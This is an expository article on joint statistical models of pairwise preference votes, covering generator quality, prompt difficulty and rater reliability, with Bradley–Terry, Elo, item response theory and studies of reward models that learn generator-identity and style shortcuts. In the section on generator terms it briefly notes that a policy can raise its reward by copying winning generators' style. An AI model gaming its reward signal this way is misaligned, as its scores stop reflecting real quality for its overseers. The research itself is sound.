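# Joint models of generator quality, prompt difficulty and rater reliability in pairwise preference data

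## What determines a preference vote

Pairwise preference data record votes between two responses to the same prompt. The rater, a human annotator or an AI judge, reads the prompt and both responses before voting for one. Developers use the votes to train a reward model, a network that scores any response to a given prompt, and then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

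A vote can depend on the generators, the prompt and the rater as well as the two texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public set of votes on the outputs of many models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 may be the better generator overall, or this answer may have fallen below Flan-T5-XXL's usual standard. The question has one right answer, so it exposes a gap in knowledge that a request for a poem might not. GPT-4's answer was also many times longer, and some raters favour length for its own sake. If the rater did not know the answer, the vote might be no more informative than a random choice.

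One vote is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. When the same generators, prompts and raters recur in different combinations across many votes, a statistical model can jointly estimate how much each contributes. Such models draw on rating systems for head-to-head contests, educational test theory and research on the reliability of judges, which developed separately.

### Collecting the votes

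*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows how much the interface for collecting preferences varies. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models reviewed a whole conversation and marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no tie. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allowed ties. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two drafts side by side. Whatever the scale, almost everyone reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before training, and keeps absolute ratings (such as 4 out of 5) separately. AI judges work from instructions similar to those for human raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models, gave its judges nearly the same guideline as its human annotators, with up to eight labelled examples at the end.

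The same rater may vote differently when shown the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A rater who independently chose the better response with probability 0.8 each time would repeat a vote at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the pairs concerned how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user. People may have no settled view on that, so their votes are presumably less consistent than votes on arithmetic would be.

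Developers often deal with this noise by discarding data. After the three-day test, the researchers used only the pairs that raters had marked "much better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, describes dropping pairs whose responses were similar. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, Nvidia had three to five annotators judge each pair and kept the three votes that agreed most closely. Such filtering reduces noise in the remaining data, but it doesn't show whether a discarded vote came from a careless rater, two equally good responses or a prompt on which differences in quality hardly show.

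### Why the pairs mix strong and weak generators

Both responses in a pair can come from one model sampled twice, but many datasets pair different generators. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta drew the two responses from different model variants and varied the randomness of the sampling to make the pairs diverse. It also collected new votes before each new round of tuning, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on text unlike its training text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes pairing two models, which could differ in strengths such as writing code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drew on 17 models. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for producing preference data automatically, 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters answer every prompt. Because that makes 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, a clustering step picks five representative responses, always including GPT-4's to guarantee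 at least one good answer.

Besides diversity, developers want contrast, since two responses of equal quality give a model little to learn from. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. They paired the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter sibling, labelled the larger model's answer as preferred without consulting any judge, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. It matched Tülu 3, an open model whose makers had relied on far larger generators and on GPT-4o as judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, takes up the recipe with a wider gap: Qwen3 32B writes every preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. When the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter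 model to imitate the 32B responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the contrast raised it to 72.9. (Both projects used the pairs for direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself.)

In data built this way, the label depends only on which generator wrote each response. If the weaker generator writes the better response, the pair gets the wrong label, and any other difference between the generators can also be used to predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how accurate such predictions are. If a stylistic feature, such as the use of headings, appears in a share p of the stronger generator's responses and a share q of the weaker one's, a classifier using only this feature picks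 the "preferred" response with accuracy 1/2 + |p − q|/2. With shares of 80% and 30%, it is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two generators does not change this.

Their experiments support this. Data from a pool of generators, ranked by an AI judge, improved the model OLMo2-1B by 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks, while data from single pairs left it about 0.1 points worse. Adding more generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. Geng and colleagues saw no such harm with their 8-billion-parameter model, so the size of the harm seems to depend on the models involved. The design confounds quality with generator style whether or not it harms the model.

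### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with some error, and prefers whichever seems stronger at that moment. Write r_i and r_j for the true scores of two responses, and ε_i and ε_j for the errors. Response i wins when r_i + ε_i > r_j + ε_j, that is, when ε_j − ε_i < r_i − r_j. Thurstone took the errors to be normal. Suppose instead that they follow a Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve that arises as the largest of many small random quantities. Then the difference between two errors follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of a win becomes

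P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the late 1920s, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. According to the paper, the model usually fits data about as well as Thurstone's version. A score gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score leaves these percentages unchanged.

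The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that each rater would always vote the same way on a given pair and that raters differ in their biases, so the only randomness is in which rater is chosen. They point out that other assumptions, which place the randomness elsewhere, lead to the same formula. The raters who reversed their votes within three days are evidence against a literal reading of the assumption that each rater always votes the same way.

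To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Call the preferred response in each vote y_w and the other y_l. Training makes the n observed votes as probable as possible, which means minimising

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the network gives an observed vote probability p, gradient descent raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.05 for a vote the network predicted at 95% and 0.8 for one it predicted at 20%. Surprising votes therefore have the largest effect, and a careless vote for the worse response in an easy pair is among the most surprising. The loss contains no information about which generator wrote each response or which rater cast the vote.

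### Elo ratings as gradient steps

Arpad Elo's rating system, in official use in chess since the 1960s, maximises the same likelihood one game at a time. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) give the update rule in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*. After i beats j, i's rating R_i rises by η σ(R_j − R_i) and j's rating R_j falls by the same amount, where η is a fixed step size. This update is a gradient ascent step of size η on the log-probability of the result, log σ(R_i − R_j). The derivative with respect to R_i is 1 − σ(R_i − R_j) = σ(R_j − R_i), and the derivative with respect to R_j is its negative. With η = 0.1 and a favourite rated one unit higher, a win for the favourite moves each rating by 0.027 and an upset moves each by 0.073.

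*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the rule in the same way. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) notes that Elo's original system, which used the normal curve, did not take exact gradient steps because its rule left out a factor that varies with the gap. The logistic version that almost everyone uses today does take exact gradient steps.

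Elo ratings keep fluctuating however many games the players have played, because the step size never shrinks. For a variant with capped ratings, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that the ratings' averages over time come close to the true Bradley–Terry scores with high probability. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) observes that the two methods have mostly served different purposes: statisticians have used Bradley–Terry to estimate a ranking, while Elo also supplies updates that take little computation as results come in. Analysts with a stored file of preference votes have no reason to process them in order and can fit all of them at once.

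### Rating generators and scoring text

Research on language models uses Bradley–Terry in two ways. A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena treats each generator as a player and estimates one score for it. A reward model has to score texts, including texts that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues report that the Arena had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 generators, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per generator. They contrast this with a typical reward-model dataset, where each response appears once and N responses yield only N/2 votes. If every response had its own free score, a single win would push the estimated gap between the two responses to infinity, and a new response would have no score.

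A reward model avoids both problems because it computes scores from features of the text, so votes on one prompt inform the scores on another. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from estimating parameters on one connected network of comparisons to learning a function from many disconnected ones. A leaderboard averages over everything a generator writes, while a reward model does not account for which generator wrote the text. A joint model can include one term for the generator and another for the text.

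Fang and colleagues also give the standard way to include measured circumstances, or covariates, in the model. Each covariate difference is multiplied by a weight estimated from the data and added to the difference in scores. The classic example is home advantage in sport, and its counterparts in preference voting are response length and position on the screen. Statisticians have few established methods for testing these weights or putting confidence intervals on them, and the theoretical foundations of models that also allow for differences between judges are still largely unsettled.

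### Item response theory

Neither a leaderboard nor the training loss has a term for the prompt itself. Educational testing supplies one. Item response theory predicts whether a test-taker will answer a question correctly from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b).

Applied to language models, the test-taker is a generator with quality θ, the question is a prompt with difficulty b, and a correct answer is an acceptable response. When θ equals b the chance is even. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with quality:

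P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Item Response Theory for NLP*, plot this curve for discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. A generator one unit above the difficulty of the prompt succeeds 62%, 73% and 88% of the time respectively. They use the parameter to find faulty test questions. In a question-answering dataset, negative discrimination, which means that better systems did worse on the item, pointed to items with errors in them. (Their notation differs from the one below: they write β for difficulty, a letter that the combined model gives to raters.)

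The Bradley–Terry model can be derived from Rasch's model by an argument that Hamilton and colleagues credit to David Andrich. Let generators i and j answer the same prompt independently, and keep only the cases in which exactly one response is acceptable. The odds that the acceptable response is i's rather than j's are exp(θ_i − b) to exp(θ_j − b). The difficulty b cancels, so i wins with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j). If the model also includes the discrimination a, b still cancels but a remains, and the probability is σ(a(θ_i − θ_j)). Raters also vote when both responses are acceptable or neither is, on finer grounds than pass or fail, so the argument motivates this form for preference votes but does not prove it.

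### Models of raters

The third tradition treats each rater's reliability as unknown. When several raters judge the same items, their pattern of agreement is evidence of whose votes follow the shared standard, and an analyst can weight the votes accordingly. Reward-model training commonly omits this step. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the idealised annotator that builders of mainstream reward models assume, often without noticing, and proposes a more practical model of how annotators behave.

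The simplest way to model departures from the ideal is to give each rater a reliability β, which multiplies the quality gap. A rater with β = 1 votes as Bradley–Terry predicts, one with β = 0 votes at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse response. Rater severity, the habit of giving everything low or high marks, is a separate trait. It distorts absolute ratings but does not affect a vote between two responses, because it shifts both scores by the same amount.

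### The combined model

Together these pieces give the probability that generator i's response beats generator j's:

P(i beats j on prompt x for rater k) = σ(β_k a_x [(θ_i + u_xi) − (θ_j + u_xj)] + w·z)

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ_i | Generator quality | Average strength of generator i on the latent scale |
| u_xi | Response deviation | How far i's response to prompt x lies above or below i's average |
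| a_x | Prompt discrimination | How strongly quality differences show in votes on prompt x |
| β_k | Rater reliability | How strongly rater k's votes follow the shared quality scale |
| z | Covariates | Measured differences between the two sides, such as length or screen position |
| w | Weights | How much each covariate shifts the vote |

The sum θ_i + u_xi is the quality of one response, which a reward model estimates as r(x, y). If every β and a is 1 and w is 0, the equation gives the ordinary reward-model probability. If u is also 0, it gives the probability used for a leaderboard. Prompt difficulty has no symbol because it cancels between the two sides of the comparison, as in the derivation from Rasch.

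The covariate term is outside the brackets because a habit of choosing the response on the left affects votes even when the two responses are equally good. The equation uses a single set of weights, which makes the simplifying assumption that this habit is equally strong in every rater and on every prompt. Doubling every β and halving every a would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so votes alone cannot determine the scales of the two multipliers separately.

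Take two generators whose qualities differ by 1, and set u and z to zero. The stronger generator's share of the votes then depends only on the prompt and the rater:

| | Reliable rater (β = 1) | Unreliable rater (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating prompt (a = 2) | 88% | 65% |
| Undiscriminating prompt (a = 0.5) | 62% | 54% |

The generators are the same in all four cells, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the votes from the 54% cell would give an estimated gap of 0.15, which makes them look almost equal. Pooling those votes with the same number from the 88% cell gives the stronger generator 71% of the votes and an estimated gap of 0.89. With that estimate, the stronger generator's predicted win rate is too low in the 88% cell, where the product of a, β and the gap is 2, and too high in the 54% cell, where the product is 0.15. This is one way that a reward model trained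 on the pooled votes becomes miscalibrated. Each vote in the 54% cell also carries much less information about the gap.

The two middle cells, at 65% and 62%, are even harder to tell apart. One comes from a poor rater on a revealing prompt and the other from a good rater on an unrevealing one, and nothing in a pooled file of votes distinguishes them. An analyst can separate them only if the data identify the rater and prompt for each vote, and if the same raters also judged other prompts and other raters judged the same prompts.

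## Separating a generator's average quality from the quality of one response

In the combined model, the quality of a response is its generator's average θ plus the response's own deviation u. The average depends on the prompts and sampling settings used to produce the responses. For example, a model that writes good code and dull poetry has a higher θ in a dataset of programming questions than in one of creative requests. The deviation u combines the generator's lasting strengths and weaknesses on a prompt with random variation from sampling. If each generator answers each prompt only once, no analysis can tell the two apart. Several answers to the same prompt make it possible to separate them, because the lasting part is the same in every answer while the random part varies.

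### Estimating both parts by partial pooling

Partial pooling lies between giving every response its own unconstrained score and scoring only the generators. It assumes that the responses' deviations from their generator's average follow a normal distribution around zero, and that the generator averages follow another normal distribution.

*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes a Bradley–Terry model of this form, in which item i has strength λ_i + U_{i,s} when person s judges it. U_{i,s} measures how much more that person favours item i than other people do. If the extra term varies by response instead of by judge, the strength becomes θ + u. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017) also puts priors on the parameters of the priors, so the head-to-head records of 30 teams largely determine how strongly the model pools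 their strengths.

Suppose that two generators differ by 1 in average quality and that each generator's responses deviate from its average with variance 2, so the difference between two deviations has variance 4. Before any vote, the best estimate of the gap between two particular responses is 1. If the stronger generator's response wins one vote, the estimate rises to about 1.9. If it loses, the estimate falls to about −0.6, so the weaker generator's response looks better. The loss moves the estimate further because it was less expected. With more votes on the same pair, the estimate would depend more on the raters' choices.

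The model pools generators the same way it pools responses. The estimate for a generator with few votes stays near the pool's average, while the estimate for one with thousands depends almost entirely on its own votes. A reward model goes further by predicting u from the text.

### Why averaging shrinks the gap between generators

When the same two generators both write responses typical of them, the stronger one wins 73% of votes. Its chance rises to 95% if the deviations add 2 to the gap and falls to 27% if they subtract 2. The logistic curve flattens as the odds become one-sided, so favourable deviations add 22 percentage points, while equally common unfavourable ones subtract 46. The average win rate is therefore below 73%.

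A standard approximation gives the size of the effect. The normal curve Φ(t√(π/8)) has the same slope as σ(t) at even odds and stays close to it elsewhere. Averaging a normal curve over normally distributed deviations gives a wider normal curve. For a gap Δ and a variance v in the difference of the deviations, converting back to the logistic form gives

average win rate ≈ σ(Δ / √(1 + πv/8)).

With Δ = 1 and v = 4, the square root is 1.60, the effective gap is 0.62, and the win rate is about 65%.

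| Variance v | Win rate at a gap of 1 | Win rate at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 78% |
| 9 | 62% | 72% |

A leaderboard fitted to the votes in the v = 4 row would show a gap of 0.62 between generators whose average qualities differ by 1. This shrinkage is hard to detect if each pair of responses gets only one vote, because a gap of 1 with v = 4 and a gap of 0.62 with no deviations predict nearly the same win rates. Estimating v requires repeated votes on the same responses, or a reward model that explains part of u from the text. The deviations also increase the number of votes needed to estimate Δ equally well. When win rates are near 50%, the number grows by a factor of about 1 + πv/8, which is 2.6 when v is 4.

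If v were the same for every pair of generators, the shrinkage would only rescale the leaderboard scores. But two versions of one model probably do well and badly on many of the same prompts, so their deviations partly cancel and v is smaller. Votes between them should then be more decisive than their leaderboard scores imply. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Votes were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts between versions of one model, 1.26 times between different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 times between models from the same lab.

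If v is 4 for unrelated generators and the factor of 1.37 multiplies the score gap, then v for two versions of one model would be about 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.76 between their deviations. Bakshi and colleagues use choice theory to explain the pattern differently. They propose that raters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Both explanations fit. Correcting for the pattern hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, so the practical effect is on the predicted odds for related models, which are about 9% too close to even when computed from the plain scores.

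### Predicting votes from the generators' names

When generators differ widely in θ, their names alone predict many votes. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three benchmarks of human preferences between AI-generated videos. They split each benchmark into five parts. For every pair in one part, they predicted a win for the generator that had beaten the other more often in the other four parts. The predictor did not use the videos. They compared it with VideoReward, the reward model with the best average score on their own benchmark.

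| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0 (four dimensions) | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% |

UnifiedReward-2.0 was more accurate than a baseline that predicts preferences from the generators' names alone on VideoGen-RewardBench, where it scored 77.5%, and on GenAI-Bench, where it scored 80.5%. On VBench-2.0, however, all nine reward models scored more than ten points below this baseline.

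These figures alone do not show that the votes are superficial. On VideoGen-RewardBench the generators' shares of wins run from 16.8% to 80.9%, and people may prefer the leading generator because its videos are better. Predicting votes from the generators' names is a baseline that a good reward model should beat, because it can also use u. In the worked example with v = 4, someone who knew only the names would predict 65% of votes correctly, compared with about 80% for someone who knew the exact quality of both responses. A reward model that only matches the baseline may have learned little about individual responses.

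There is some evidence that VideoReward relies on generator identity. VBench-2.0 includes two generators that were in VideoReward's training data and two that were not. VideoReward's scores put both familiar generators above their human win rates and both unfamiliar ones below. It gave CogVideo a win rate of 40.9%, close to the 44.8% that CogVideo had in the training data, but the human win rate on VBench-2.0 was only 28.1%. Sora, which was not in the training data, got 47.9% against a human rate of 61.9%. Li and colleagues calculate that, with only four generators, chance alone would produce this pattern one time in eight.

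Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, ran a similar test on text. In their dataset, EmoPrefer, seven generators wrote descriptions of the emotions in video clips, and one person judged each pair. On 1,625 pairs without ties, a logistic regression given only the generators' names scored 65.5 on a weighted F1 measure. Two 7-billion-parameter judges, fine-tuned on the same preferences, scored 66.5 from the text and 66.8 with video and sound added. Description length alone scored 56.1. When the researchers shuffled the names, the regression's score fell to 47.3.

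In 552 pairs, the person preferred the description from the generator that usually loses. The fine-tuned judges still chose the usual winner in 59% to 80% of these pairs. A judge not trained on these labels did so in 64%, so part of the tendency comes from preferences the model had before fine-tuning. EmoPrefer is a narrow test because a description can only be checked against its clip, and people may have voted largely on how well it was written.

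The text of an ordinary chat response can also identify the model that wrote it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a classifier that identified whether a response came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy stayed high when prompts fixed the length and format of the answers, and it barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words. A reward model can therefore learn which generators tend to win without being given their names. It may also favour some generators for reasons unrelated to the votes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

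### Delta learning and its limits

When each pair matches a fixed stronger generator with a fixed weaker one, the label depends only on θ, not on u. In their delta learning experiment, Geng and colleagues still raised their model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4 using such pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0.

The labels were often wrong for individual pairs. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of them, preferring the smaller model's response in about one pair in five. Training on GPT-4o's judgments instead gave a similar result, 62.9. Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance improved with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Only two pairings made the trained model worse, 72B with 32B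 and 72B with 14B.

One of their smaller experiments shows why systematic differences in style matter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it averaged 81.1. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4. Preference training pushed the model towards more headings, far beyond the number in either type of training response. The training targeted headings deliberately, but a difference in style that merely accompanies quality could grow in the same way.

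Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a less accurate teacher's, and it improves if the accuracy difference outweighs the overlap between the teachers' errors and its own. With many dimensions, the errors of most teacher pairs hardly overlap with the student's. Curci and colleagues object that a fixed pair's consistent differences in style can overwhelm the useful signal.

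To test this, they kept the prompts of a preference dataset for OLMo 2 but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, always labeling the Qwen3-4B response as preferred. They trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data, which came from many generators and an AI judge, improved all six, by 0.5 to 3.8 points on average over seven benchmarks. With the replacement responses, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.6, and every model did worse than with the original data. Four other generator pairs, tried on a subset of the models, also did much worse on average than the original data.

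During training, the models were about 27% more accurate at telling preferred from rejected responses on single-pair data than on the original data, yet their benchmark results were worse. That suggests they had found an easy cue. Length is one candidate, since Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of pairs. It cannot be the only one, because the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and also gave weak results. On maths problems, a classifier that saw 11 formatting features and no content reached an AUROC of 83% for one generator pair and 100% for another. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random preferred response above a random rejected one.)

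They then drew responses from nine generators, sorted into three tiers by benchmark results, and always preferred the response from the higher tier. No judge saw the responses. The table gives the average change in points over seven benchmarks:

| Trained model | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
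| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Diversity helped three of the four models, mostly on instruction following. The larger pool also changed the quality gaps between the paired responses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of style. The judge's remaining advantage fits the θ + u decomposition, because a tier reflects only θ and a judge can also respond to u. Adding generators also doesn't remove every cue. If better models tend to write longer answers, length still predicts the label.

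### Including a generator term

One remedy is to add a term g_i for each generator i during training, so that the probability of a vote for y_1 becomes σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) + g_i − g_j), and to use only r afterwards. The network can then fit the votes without encoding which generator wrote each response.

r can still detect which generator wrote a response. Adding a constant to g_i and subtracting it from r on all of generator i's responses therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged. This means the votes cannot determine how much of θ belongs in r, which depends instead on the penalties or priors the developer adds. If g includes all of θ, it includes real quality as well as style. For example, GPT-4's wider knowledge would count towards its g, and r would learn only what separates GPT-4's better answers from its worse ones.

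Yang and colleagues tried a version of this on EmoPrefer. Their reward model added up three scores, for content, length and generator. They penalized correlation between the content score and either length or the generator's usual win rate, and used only the content score for prediction. On text, the model scored 50.5, against 61.3 for the same design without the penalty. On the 552 pairs won by the usual loser, it chose the usual winner only 48% of the time. The penalty stopped the model from relying on generators' usual win rates, but also removed almost all its predictive ability. Either the labels contained little else that the model could learn, or the penalty also removed real quality differences from the content score, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

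A new policy, the language model being trained with the reward model, has no estimated g. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on other models' outputs may be misleading. The missing g doesn't affect the ranking of two responses from the same policy, because it would cancel. But the policy's training still depends on what r learned. If r still rewards the style of the generators that usually won, the policy can raise its score by copying that style. If r has lost the qualities on which good generators consistently differ from bad ones, the policy gets no reward for acquiring them.

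### Removing the cues

Developers can instead try to make r insensitive to features that identify the generator. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise correlation between the reward and a list of features such as length and tone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, need no generator labels. They edit the surface features of each preferred response, measure how much the reward model's margin changes, and give less weight to pairs with large changes. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 41.3% to 50.0%.

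Both methods target surface features rather than generator identity. A classifier can still identify the generator when length and format are fixed, so a reward model that ignores these features probably could too. Removing the influence of surface features is less likely to discard information about real quality than penalising identity itself, but it leaves the reward model more able to use identity as a shortcut.

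### Balancing the pairs

Balancing changes the data so that a generator's identity no longer predicts the label. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping pairs from different generators but equalising the number of wins within each combination of generators. If one generator wins 650 of 1,000 votes, the developer could keep 350 wins for each side and discard the other 300 votes. The two generators would then wrongly appear equally good on average. This hides real quality, as does a generator term that absorbs all of θ.

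Pairs from a single generator avoid that distortion, because the difference in θ is zero and only u can explain the votes. They also resemble the reward model's task during RLHF, which is to rank several outputs of one policy. Li and colleagues built such pairs for video by altering one property at a time, for example by shuffling the order of the segments. When they trained without the pairs that compared different generators, accuracy on three benchmarks of human votes fell by only 1.9, 1.6 and 0.5 points. Part of that loss may come from losing the shortcut, since recognising generators raises accuracy on at least two of these benchmarks.

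Single-generator pairs can also work for text. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled pairs of maths solutions from one 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whichever combination of right and wrong final answers the pairs contained. Even training it to prefer wrong answers over right ones helped, so part of the gain evidently did not depend on correctness. The main limitation of such pairs is that if the generator never answers a question correctly, none of its pairs will contain a correct answer for the reward model to learn from.

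A leaderboard needs the generator term, θ, because that is the quantity it estimates. For a reward model that will score a new policy, the evidence favours pairs in which both responses come from the same generator, supplemented by pairs from a diverse pool to cover qualities that no single generator varies in. None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same votes. A developer can check any of the approaches by leaving every response from one generator out of training and comparing the win rate implied by the reward model's scores with that generator's human win rate.

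## How a prompt's difficulty affects a comparison

A hard prompt lowers the quality of most generators' responses. But a preference vote compares two responses to the same prompt, so difficulty has no effect on the vote if it lowers the quality of both responses by the same amount.

### Why difficulty cancels

Let s(x, y) be the score response y would have if prompt x had average difficulty, and suppose that the prompt's actual difficulty lowers every response's score by b_x. The difference between two responses is then

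r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = [s(x, y_1) − b_x] − [s(x, y_2) − b_x] = s(x, y_1) − s(x, y_2).

Two responses with scores of 3 and 2 split the votes 73% to 27%. If the prompt were five units harder, the scores would be −2 and −3 and the split would be the same. Since every value of b_x gives the same probabilities, no number of votes can reveal which value is right.

The result also holds for other ways of adding prompt difficulty to the model. Suppose the log-odds that y_1 beats y_2 included a term h(x) that depended only on the prompt. Swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the log-odds but would leave h(x) unchanged, so h(x) must be zero. The one exception is an effect of presentation, such as a stronger habit of choosing the left-hand response on long prompts, which is unrelated to difficulty. Covariates that describe the prompt, such as its length or topic, also cancel because they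 have the same value for both responses.

Likewise, adding the same amount to a reward model's scores for all responses to one prompt would not change the training loss. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, unless other data connect the two prompts.

### What raters do when both responses pass or both fail

Difficulty affects how often raters have a clear difference to vote on. The table uses Rasch's model for two generators with qualities 1 and 0 that answer independently.

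| Difficulty b | Both acceptable | Neither acceptable | Exactly one acceptable | Stronger generator's share of the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 97.5% | 0.01% | 2.4% | 73% |
| 0 | 36.6% | 13.4% | 50.0% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 93.5% | 6.4% | 73% |

The last column is constant because difficulty cancels in pairs with exactly one acceptable response. But such pairs are rare on the very easy and very hard prompts, so the overall win rate there depends on how raters vote when both responses are acceptable or neither is.

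If raters can still tell a good correct answer from a mediocre one, and their votes follow the same quality gap, the stronger generator wins 73% of the time at every difficulty. If they choose at random whenever both responses pass or both fail, its win rate is 1/2 + (p_i − p_j)/2, where p_i and p_j are the two generators' chances of writing an acceptable response. That comes to 62% at difficulty b = 0 and about 51% at b = 4 or b = −4. In the second case, very easy and very hard prompts push the votes towards even odds, as low discrimination does.

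How difficulty affects a comparison probably depends on the type of prompt. A rater may have no reason to prefer one correct answer to an arithmetic question over another, but two acceptable poems can still differ a great deal.

### Discrimination and interaction

Apart from presentation effects, a prompt can change the odds in two ways. The first is its discrimination a_x, which multiplies the quality gap. A positive a_x affects how one-sided the votes are but not which generator they favour.

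The second is an interaction between prompt and generator, which in the combined model is the lasting part of the response deviation u. A simple version lets generators differ in how much they suffer from difficulty. If generator i loses c_i units of quality for each unit of difficulty, the gap on prompt x is

(θ_i − θ_j) − (c_i − c_j) b_x.

If c_i equals c_j, difficulty cancels as before. Suppose instead that i is better than j by 1 unit on a prompt of difficulty 0, but loses half a unit more than j for each added unit of difficulty. Its win rate against j is then 73% at b = 0, 50% at b = 2 and 27% at b = 4. The instruction term in length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of chat models, has this form.

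Votes from Chatbot Arena contain interactions of this general kind. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and measured how far each generator's results on a topic departed from what its overall score predicted. They then compared these departures between pairs of models. In the newer of their two main datasets, the correlation was 0.34 higher for two versions of one model than for unrelated models, 0.12 higher for different sizes within one generation, and 0.15 higher for other pairs from the same lab.

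That supports the idea that shared strengths make votes between related generators unusually decisive, but the next test fits it less well. Bakshi and colleagues gave every generator a separate score for each topic, which should have reduced the extra decisiveness if shared strengths caused it. Instead, the multiplier for versions of one model rose from about 1.2 to 1.46. If shared strengths are the cause, they must lie mostly within topics. That is possible with only twenty topics, since "code" alone covers many different tasks.

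### RedTeam Arena, where the prompt is an opponent

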